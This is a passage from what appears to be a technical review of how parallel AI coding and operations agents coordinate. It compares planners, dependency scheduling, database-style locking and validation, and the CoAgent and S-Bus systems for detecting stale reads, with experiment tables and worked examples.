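| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The result for Opus 4.8 is far too large to be chance. With the small model, Haiku 4.5, the planner's success rate was 0.60, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.88. Muku attributes the failures to poor execution, such as an incomplete switch to the new field. In tests with up to eight agents relying on the changed field, all of them adapted with the planner and none did without it, but Muku ran each test only three times.

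However, besides scheduling the work, the planner told the second agent exactly how the field would change and had it write code for the new version. The warning was only that a teammate might be editing something. Muku made it vague on purpose, arguing that real warnings are vague. The planner also set the merge order and gave its information earlier than the warning came. Muku acknowledges that the test measures the combined effect of all these differences.

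The planner most likely succeeded because it supplied the new field name, which otherwise existed only in the other agent's worktree. Warned agents had no way to find out that name, and their replies show that they knew something might change but used the old field anyway, so lateness doesn't fully explain the result. Merge order can't explain it by itself either, because two clean edits to different files produce the same program in either order.

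Another test in NP-Bench supports this. A repository contained two interchangeable login systems, and nothing in the code showed which one the team had approved. Agents in a new session chose the wrong one in all five runs without a record of the decision, and the right one in all five runs with it. The results were the same for Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5.

An orchestrator may therefore get the same benefit without a planner. If it knows that the field will change to cents, it can put this in both subagents' instructions. A change that a subagent decides on halfway through its work is harder to handle, because no earlier instruction could have mentioned it.

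### Can a late but specific warning work?

NP-Bench compared early, specific instructions with a late, vague warning. To separate timing from detail, it would also need a late warning that states exactly what changed. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, tested something similar with a single agent that answers questions from files. As soon as the agent had read a false statement in a file, the software replaced it with the true one. The agent then had to answer correctly despite the old text in its context. In some versions it received a notice after the change, and in another the software corrected or removed the outdated text itself. The table gives correct answers out of 40:

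| Model | No notice | Alert naming the changed file | Old and new text shown | Context corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

All the notices came after the agent had read the false statement, but the more detailed ones helped much more. Enforcement may explain part of the advantage, because agents in the third version could not answer until they had looked at the changes. Sonnet 5 also used more tokens in that version, about 1.08 million, compared with 610,000 with alerts and 503,000 when the software corrected the context.

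The logs for GLM 5.2 show that the bare alert often failed because the agent didn't reread the file afterward. The agent answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file and in 6 of the 22 where it didn't. An alert was therefore nearly sufficient if the agent acted on it and could look up the current facts. The warned agents in NP-Bench couldn't look them up, because rereading their own copies would only have shown them the old field.

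These results don't settle how well late warnings work for parallel coding. Changing an answer takes little work, but a subagent may already have written hundreds of lines of code that rely on the old format. The software in this test also corrected only the text the agent had read, not any summaries or plans based on it. *CoAgent* (2026) argues more hopefully that an agent can repair just the affected steps if it learns exactly what changed.

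### Plans based on uncertain information

Muku wrote the scopes by hand and assumed they were accurate. In five live runs, Opus 4.8 agents respected them, putting their new code in a separate file when told to leave a teammate's file alone. A real orchestrator has to predict the scopes. Under STORM, with up to eight subagents, 35% of first-round tasks overlapped with another task's files.

Such predictions are difficult. Subramanian and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of two new pull requests and asked whether both would change the same file. The model rated an overlapping pair as riskier than a non-overlapping one about 70% of the time. Combining its ratings with data such as timing raised this to 74%. An orchestrator that writes the tasks itself might do better.

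Conflicts that come from changes a branch has inherited can't be detected from even accurate lists of edited files. The researchers also gave Haiku 4.5 the complete lists of files that two agents had edited, but not the history of their branches. It identified 92% of the merge conflicts in which the agents had edited a common file, but only 2 of the 79 in which they had not. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes a stricter system in which each agent declares its starting version, the resources it will change and its dependencies before writing. The system can enforce these declarations, and agents can revise them as the work changes.

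The best live evidence for scheduling comes from Co-Coder, a system that infers the dependencies instead of receiving them from a person. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, have a model read a project's requirements and write a blueprint that lists what each file will define and which other files it will use. A program then divides the files among agents, aiming to minimise

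*T* = *W* + *α* · *C*.

*W* is the length of the longest chain of work, *C* measures how much agents depend on files that other agents write, and *α* sets how much those dependencies count. Suppose `pricing.py` takes six minutes to write, `coupons.py` takes four, and `checkout.py` takes five but needs the finished `pricing.py`. One agent would need 15 minutes. Three agents would need 11, because `checkout.py` has to wait for `pricing.py`, and the agent writing `checkout.py` would have to learn how another agent's code works. Two agents would also need 11 minutes if one wrote both of those files, and neither agent would depend on the other's work.

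Co-Coder finds such groups and releases each file for writing once the files it depends on are finished. All the arrangements in the experiment used the same small model, GPT-5 mini, and started from the same blueprint. The figures are averages per project:

| Arrangement | DevEval: tests passed | Time | Cost | CodeProjectEval: tests passed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56.8% | 800 s | $0.25 | 20.1% | 2,756 s | $1.03 |
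| One agent per file, no schedule | 57.7% | 806 s | $0.36 | 23.3% | 1,771 s | $1.65 |
| Claude Code agent team | 54.1% | 536 s | $0.23 | 16.3% | 680 s | $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 68.1% | 442 s | $0.18 | 34.1% | 1,315 s | $0.67 |

Every arrangement had the blueprint, so extra information about the interfaces can't explain Co-Coder's lead, though it probably explains the planner's lead in NP-Bench. Co-Coder groups related files, controls the order of the work and sends failing tests back to the agent responsible, and the comparison doesn't show how much each of these contributes to its lead.

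More than half of Co-Coder's 10-point lead over unscheduled agents on DevEval comes from one project, where it passed six of seven tests and the unscheduled agents passed two. On CodeProjectEval, the gains are spread over most of the 18 projects. Gains over a single agent were generally larger when files depended more heavily on each other. This pattern has a limit, because when nearly every file depends on every other, Co-Coder puts them all in one group for a single agent.

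## Database methods for agents: locks, retries and notifications

Muku's planner and Co-Coder prevent conflicts by predicting which files each agent will need. Database software usually can't predict what its users will do, so it lets them start, tracks what each one reads and writes, and ensures the result is sound whatever the timing. Several researchers have tried to give agents the same guarantee.

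### What databases guarantee

A *transaction* is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit. *Serializability* means that when transactions overlap, the outcome is the same as if they had run one at a time in some order.

Suppose an order in the online shop stands at 10,000 cents. One transaction takes off 500 cents for a member, and another takes off ten percent for a bulk order. If they run one at a time, the total ends at 8,550 cents when the member discount comes first and 8,500 when the bulk discount does. If both read 10,000 and then save their own result, the total ends at 9,500 or 9,000, and one discount is lost. Running the transactions one at a time can't produce either of those totals, so the outcome is not serializable. Both 8,550 and 8,500 are serializable outcomes, so if it matters which discount comes first, the shop has to specify that separately.

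Databases rarely compare outcomes directly. They use a stricter test that draws an arrow from one transaction to another whenever the first has to come earlier. There are three reasons to draw an arrow from A to B:

- B read something that A had written.
- A and B wrote the same item, and A wrote it first.
- A read an item before B changed it.

If the arrows never form a loop, some order of the transactions fits them all and the outcome is serializable. In the lost update, each transaction read the total before the other changed it, so the arrows point both ways and form a loop.

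*Two-phase locking* uses locks to prevent loops. A transaction takes a shared lock on whatever it reads and an exclusive lock on whatever it writes. Many transactions can hold a shared lock on the same item, but an exclusive lock blocks all other transactions from locking it. A transaction takes all its locks before releasing any, and in the common version it keeps them all until it finishes. In the shop, both transactions can take a shared lock and read the total. Each then needs an exclusive lock, which it can't get until the other releases its shared lock. The database resolves this *deadlock* by canceling one of the transactions, undoing anything it wrote and running it again.

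*Commit-time validation* is the classic form of optimistic concurrency control. Each transaction reads without locks and keeps its changes in a private buffer. When the transaction is ready to commit (make its changes permanent), the database checks whether anything it read has since changed. If nothing has, the changes take effect together. Otherwise the database discards them and the transaction starts over. STORM runs a similar check on every save, so an agent that hits a conflict loses only that edit, not its whole task.

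### Why these methods fit agents badly

*CoAgent*, a June 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes three difficulties in applying database methods to agents. The first is that an agent's task lasts minutes or hours, while a database transaction usually lasts milliseconds. Cursor's agents slowed down badly when they shared a lock on a single file, and two-phase locking would make them hold a lock on every file they had read until the task was done. Commit-time validation avoids the waiting, but one conflict at the end means discarding all the reasoning done for the task.

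Agents also read far more than they need. They search whole repositories and list everything on a server before they start. Suppose every file has a 1% chance of changing while an agent works, independently of the others. An agent that has read five files then has a 5% chance of failing validation, and one that has read 200 files has an 87% chance. Most of those changes would not affect the agent's work, but neither method can distinguish them from the changes that would.

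The third difficulty is that many agents act on live systems. An agent that repairs a server has to apply its change to see whether it worked, so it can't keep the change in a buffer. Two-phase locking lets it act immediately, but breaking a deadlock requires cancelling an agent and undoing its changes, and the system may offer no general way to undo them.

Yang and colleagues conclude that neither method is better for agents in general. The choice depends on how often agents need the same resource and whether it is worse to wait or to redo work. They add that faster models would help both methods, since an agent that spends less time reasoning holds its locks more briefly and gives others less time to change what it has read.

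### The faulty copy

The main example in *CoAgent* comes from a run on Kubernetes, software that manages programs on a group of servers. A Kubernetes *deployment* specifies which packaged version of a program, or *image*, to run and how many copies. A faulty release had put three deployments, including one called `geo`, on the wrong image. A repair agent had to find and fix every affected deployment. A second agent had to prepare a *canary* for `geo`, a trial deployment that would later receive a small share of real traffic. It was told to copy `geo`'s current image.

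| Time | Action | What is now out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The repair agent lists all deployments and finds three with the wrong image | Nothing |
| 4.5 s | The canary agent reads `geo`'s image, which is still the faulty one | Nothing |
| 6.1 s | The canary agent creates `geo-canary` with the faulty image | The repair agent's list, which lacks `geo-canary` |
| 8.2 s | The repair agent puts the correct image on its three deployments | The canary agent's record of `geo`'s image |

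Both agents reported success, but `geo-canary` still had the faulty image. It was set to run no copies until the next release, so no alarm would go off before customers reached it.

Running the two agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided this. If the repair agent had finished first, the canary agent would have copied the correct image. If the canary agent had finished first, the repair agent would have found and fixed all four faulty deployments. The arrow test also gives a loop, because each agent read something before the other changed it.

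The agents never wrote to the same object. The repair agent changed existing deployments and the canary agent created a new one, so a rule giving each agent its own area to write in would have allowed every step. The tasks do fail the UT Austin test for independent tasks, which also compares what one task reads with what the other writes. Separate copies would not have helped either, since nobody can copy a live server cluster and merge the copies afterwards.

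The researchers say that a stronger model would have acted the same way, because every step was correct when the agent took it. That seems too strong, because the repair agent saw `geo-canary` in the list during its final check but judged that it wasn't part of the incident. A more careful agent might have looked at the image `geo-canary` was using.

### How CoAgent works

CoAgent, the researchers' system, gives every agent a rank before it starts. The agents all run at the same time, but four rules are meant to make the result the same as if they had run one after another in order of rank.

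1. **Reading.** An agent sees its own changes and those of lower-ranked agents. The software hides changes by higher-ranked agents, which in the intended order haven't happened yet.
2. **Notices.** If an agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, the software tells the higher-ranked agent the new value. That agent decides whether the change matters and corrects whatever depended on the old value.
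3. **Writing.** Changes take effect immediately. If a lower-ranked agent's change arrives late, the software undoes the higher-ranked changes to the same object, applies the late one and then reapplies the others.
4. **Waiting.** If nobody can undo an action, such as sending an email or making a payment, the agent has to wait until every lower-ranked agent has finished.

In the server example, suppose the repair agent ranks first. Its list correctly leaves out `geo-canary`. When it repairs `geo`, the software notifies the canary agent, which had read the old image. In the researchers' run, the canary agent checked `geo` again, corrected the canary with one command 6.4 seconds after the repair, and kept the rest of its work. If the ranks were reversed, the software would notify the repair agent of the new deployment, and the repair agent would then have a fourth deployment to fix.

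The shop's discounts illustrate the third rule. Suppose the member discount ranks first, but the bulk discount arrives first and lowers the total from 10,000 to 9,000 cents. When the member discount arrives, CoAgent restores the total to 10,000, subtracts 500 and takes off ten percent again, which gives 8,550. CoAgent skips these steps when the higher-ranked agent's change ignores the old value. If that agent has set the total to 7,000, a late change from a lower-ranked agent would have been overwritten anyway, so CoAgent records the late change and leaves the total alone.

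A CoAgent tool has to prepare for undoing a change before making it. For example, it must save a database's contents before deleting it, or there will be nothing to rebuild it from. To hide changes to files, the software keeps a copy after every change and shows each agent the right one. For something like a list of running programs, it records the list after each change. If neither method is possible, it temporarily undoes the higher-ranked changes while the lower-ranked agent reads.

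### Why notices go only one way

The paper shows that if the ranks are dropped and every agent is told about every change that affects it, the agents can keep correcting their work forever. For example, suppose two settings, *x* and *y*, both start at 8. One agent has to set *x* to half of *y*, and the other has to set *y* to half of *x*. Both read 8 and write 4. Each then learns that the other setting is now 4 and corrects its own to 2. Those corrections trigger new notices, so both write 1, then 0.5, and so on.

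When the agents are ranked, the first agent sets *x* to 4 and gets no notice about *y*. The second agent, which has already set *y* to 4, is notified that *x* is now 4 and changes *y* to 2. Running the agents one after the other gives the same values. Because notices go only from lower to higher ranks, an agent is never notified of a correction that its own change caused.

The same rule makes CoAgent a poor fit for some work that subagents do together. If the member subagent ranks below the bulk subagent, it can't see a helper function that the bulk subagent has just written, and it won't be notified about it. Two subagents that have to agree on an interface need information to flow both ways. The researchers limit their goal to peer agents with separate requests and explicitly exclude the subagents of one parent.

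### What the proof assumes

The researchers sketch a proof that CoAgent's results are serializable. The undo rule puts all the writes in order of rank. The reading rule and the notices together give each agent the values it would have read if the lower-ranked agents had finished before it started. Every arrow in the test therefore points from a lower rank to a higher one, and a loop is impossible. The proof rests on three assumptions:

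- Each agent would succeed if it ran alone, and every possible order gives it a suitable starting point.
- Agents touch shared state only through tools that declare what they read and change, and they read each notice before their next action.
- An agent that receives a notice correctly judges whether it matters, and redoes exactly the work that depended on the old value.

The third assumption is about how a language model behaves, so no proof can establish it. In 5 of the researchers' 100 trials with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, an agent received a notice but misjudged its relevance. The error rate could be higher in other settings, since Liu, Fang and Qian's agents sometimes answered wrongly even after seeing the old and new text.

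The second assumption rules out the ordinary command line, where one command can read or change almost anything without declaring it. CoAgent instead has a separate agent that builds tools on request and may look at the system but not change it. For each tool, this agent declares what the tool reads and writes and adds a way to undo the changes. Over 71 server tasks it built 25 tools, half of them during the first 13 tasks. Agents with these tools completed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for agents using the command line, and they took 20% less time and cost 14% less. This shows that the restriction need not make agents less capable. The comparison doesn't test how well CoAgent handles conflicts, and much of the gain came from the growing set of tools, which gave agents hints about what to check.

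### Ten pairs of conflicting tasks

To compare the methods, the researchers took five tasks from WorkBench, a simulated office, and five from AIOpsLab, which has agents diagnose and repair faults on a real Kubernetes cluster. Because the tasks in these collections don't interfere with each other, the researchers wrote a conflicting second task by hand for each of the ten. They ran every pair ten times with each method and counted a run as correct if its result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

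Without coordination, only 13% of runs were correct. Both database methods raised this sharply, and CoAgent came within about 5% of running the agents one at a time. The table gives speed and token use relative to running them one at a time. The last column is the time for one run of the server example:

| Method | Speed | Tokens | Restarts per run | Server example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1.00 | 1.00 | None | 50.2 s |
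| No coordination | About 1.5 | Close to 1 | None | 31.8 s, wrong result |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | Well above 1 | 0.81, after deadlocks | 53.1 s |
| Commit-time validation | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95, after failed checks | 63.7 s |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | None | 32.8 s |

Locking saved almost no time, because the agents began by reading widely and took shared locks on everything they read. They deadlocked as soon as each needed to change something the other had read. In the server example, the canary agent lost its first attempt and spent about 21 seconds waiting. With validation instead, the canary agent finished, failed the check because it had read the whole cluster, and discarded about 32 seconds of work to correct one setting.

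The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage. An agent that lost a conflict had its context cleared and started over, although a real system could let it keep what it had learned, as STORM does. The results are therefore only weak evidence against checks on single edits. Every pair was also designed to conflict, so the table shows how the methods perform when conflict is certain. If only one pair in twenty conflicted, validation would rarely have to restart an agent and would run nearly as fast as no coordination.

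Unlike these agents, an orchestrator could also tell the canary subagent that a repair was under way, or wait until the repair was finished to start that subagent. In the server example, running the two tasks in sequence took 17 seconds longer than CoAgent and needed no special tools.

### A study that favours locks

Another study from June 2026 found locking more attractive. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, tested small teams of GPT-4o agents on three kinds of job. In the first, an editor and a reviewer shared a document. In the second, one agent wrote a plan and another carried it out. In the third, three agents reported, prioritised and resolved a support ticket. Khan counted the sessions in which an agent saved work based on a value that another agent had since changed, with 100 sessions for each number:

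| Method | Edit and review | Plan and execute | Support ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snapshot isolation | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Khan recommends locks where wasting a model's work is worse than losing an agent's contribution. That condition matters because the software silently drops an agent's operation if the agent can't get the lock, instead of making it wait. In the first job, the locks dropped the reviewer's change in every session, so the score of 0% is partly because the reviewer never saved anything. In an earlier test with scripted agents, the locks dropped 285 operations over 700 runs. CoAgent's locks made agents wait and restart, which is why they had deadlocks and Khan's did not. The two studies disagree about locking largely because they tested different kinds of locks.

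*Snapshot isolation* is related to commit-time validation. Each transaction reads the data as it stood when the transaction began, and the database checks for conflicts when the transaction saves. In Khan's version, the check ran only if the agent had something to save. In the three failures, an agent read an old version of the ticket and passed on its conclusion without saving anything, so no check ran. Research subagents similarly read sources and send back a report, so a system that checks only saved files would miss a report based on outdated information.

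A stricter version, *serializable snapshot isolation*, also checks agents that save nothing. Khan recommends it elsewhere in the paper as the standard protection against stale reads, so the paper does not support locks in every case.

Khan's figures also help to explain why retries were so expensive in CoAgent's tests. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, Khan varied how many agents competed for the same data. The extra tokens rose in a straight line with the share of attempts that failed:

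extra tokens ≈ 0.1% + 108% × (share of attempts rejected).

If one attempt in ten fails, the agents use about 11% more tokens, and if half fail, about 54% more. Each failure means repeating roughly one answer. In CoAgent's tests, nearly every run had a failure, and each failure meant redoing an entire task. Retries can therefore use few extra tokens when conflicts are rare and each retry is short.

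### Stale reads that make no difference

A stale read is harmful only if the agent would have acted differently on the current value. Khan tested this by giving agents the same context twice, once with the old value and once with the new one. In sessions from the first and third jobs, the old value was usually an empty entry that another agent filled in moments later. The reviewer changed its decision in all 43 cases. The agent that resolved tickets changed its decision in 18 of 33, since the ticket often contained enough information. The editor, which wrote a definition without relying on what it had read, changed its decision in none of 100 cases.

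This supports CoAgent's central idea that an agent should judge whether a change matters. A system that rejects every outdated save would have made the editor needlessly repeat its work 100 times. But CoAgent's approach depends on the agent's judgement, and a reviewer that wrongly dismissed a notice would have let a bad review through.

Khan also studied what happens when an agent withdraws a plan after another has acted on it, which can easily happen under an orchestrator. A planner proposed how to handle a ticket, an executor acted on the plan, and a supervisor could then cancel the plan. The supervisor cancelled 120 plans over 600 sessions with three models. Without protection, the executor's result stayed in place every time. Software that recorded which work depended on which plan removed all 120 results. It was designed to do this, so the test mainly shows that the software works. The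 approach fails if the executor has already done something irreversible.

Even one agent's actions can take effect in the wrong order. LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, runs tool calls in parallel if the model requests several at once. Khan asked models to create a database, fill it and then open it to users. GPT-4o mini requested several steps together in all 30 runs, and the steps finished out of order in 22. In some runs, opening the database was the fastest step and finished first, so users were sent to a database that did not yet exist. The log still listed the steps in the order requested, so a developer reading it would have seen nothing wrong. The delays were simulated, so the rate doesn't predict how often this happens in real use. Running the calls one after another solved the problem.

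### Reads that the software can't see

Any method that checks for stale reads needs a record of what each agent has read. *S-Bus* (Khan, May 2026) describes software that builds this record without relying on the agents to report their reads. S-Bus sits between the agents and a set of shared documents, and logs the version number of each document an agent fetches. When the agent later saves its own document, S-Bus rejects the save if any other document the agent fetched has since changed.

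In one test, four agents planned a data pipeline, with one document each. When S-Bus counted stale saves but let them through, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated version of another agent's document. When it rejected stale saves, none of 638 saves did, but it rejected nearly one attempt for every save that succeeded.

However, the log can miss a lot. In another test, 74% of the agents' document references were to documents they had not fetched in that step. *CoAgent* cites this figure as a weakness of the approach, but the figure overstates the gap, because an agent may fetch a document in step 5 and rely on it from memory in step 12. S-Bus keeps the earlier entry, so it can still detect that the document has changed. Over the whole session, the log covered 99.8% of the documents that agents said they had used. This figure is also unreliable and may understate the gap, because a human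 checker found that about half of the agents' claims to have used a document were wrong.

The main gap is information that reaches an agent without a fetch. Subagents often start from an orchestrator's summary of files they have never opened. If the orchestrator writes that prices are in dollars and another subagent then switches them to cents, the log has no entry to compare with the change. An orchestrator could close part of this gap by listing the files and versions behind its summary in each subagent's instructions. S-Bus lets agents declare what they have read, but nobody has tested whether orchestrators would do so reliably.

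Khan also tried to recover the missing reads from the agents' output. A keyword search found only 7% of the documents that agents said they had used. A second language model found 59% to 77%, but this required an extra model call for each step.

### Valid saves can still contradict each other

Agents can read the latest version of a document and still make changes that contradict each other. Khan had four agents write to a shared document, such as a plan for an investment portfolio. Without checks, most changes were overwritten, and a model that graded the final documents found contradictions in 77 of 90. With checks and retries, more changes survived, but the model found contradictions in all 90. One agent might set the share of stocks to 65%, and the next could read that and make a valid change to 60%, because nobody had decided what the share should be.

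When each agent had its own document, all 600 results were rated coherent in the same kind of grading, with or without checks. The checks prevented stale saves but made no visible difference to quality. Nobody has compared this grading with human judgement, so subtler errors may have gone unnoticed.

Retries also work poorly when many agents want the same document. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of success within *k* attempts is 1 − *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. With four agents, S-Bus rejected 65% of attempts, so an agent would have an 88% chance of succeeding within five attempts. With 16 agents, it rejected 86%, which would lower that chance to 54%, and an agent would need about 19 attempts for a 95% chance. If each attempt takes a minute of reasoning, taking turns is better.

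### How many failures come from timing?

Yang and colleagues make the broadest claim for database methods. In their position paper (latest version August 2026), they argue that many failures blamed on poor communication are problems of timing and shared state. They want developers to build in conflict detection and isolation from the start. They limit the claim to agents that read or change shared state during long reasoning, and accept that other systems may suffer more from poor planning or reasoning.

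They answer four objections. They argue that better models can't be relied on to sort out conflicts by talking, because conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, and negotiation uses up tokens. They also say that database methods can't be applied unchanged, because agents are slow, expensive and unpredictable, and that merging everything automatically isn't enough, because identical copies can still be wrong, as the shop's merged discounts were. They accept that existing tools such as code branches and automated tests are a good starting point, but say that agents still need versions they can use themselves, with clear rules for isolating, checking and undoing work.

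Some of their evidence is weaker than their argument. They blame stale reads and inconsistent state for the 36.9% of failures that Cemri and colleagues classed as misalignment between agents, although that category covers much more. They also cite MegaAgent, a system that took 800 seconds with parallel work and 4,505 without it. This shows that parallel work is faster, but does not show whether controlling conflicts makes it more reliable.

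Khan searched the public part of Cemri and colleagues' records for stale reads, in which an agent saves work based on a value that another agent has since changed. The software could interpret 600 of the 1,242 runs and found no stale reads in them, but few of those runs had agents reading and then changing shared data. The other runs might contain stale reads, but the result makes it unlikely that they caused a third of the failures.

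Failures are easy to produce when agents share something they can change. Khan ran six teams modelled on published examples for popular frameworks, 100 times each. Five teams had no shared workspace and no stale reads. In the sixth, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, and 90 of the 100 runs had at least one stale read. Khan also tested Letta, which lets several agents share a block of memory. In each of six rounds, four agents each tried to add a step to a shared plan at the same time, and 18 of the 24 additions disappeared without an error. Letta's documentation warns of this and advises giving each agent its own section.
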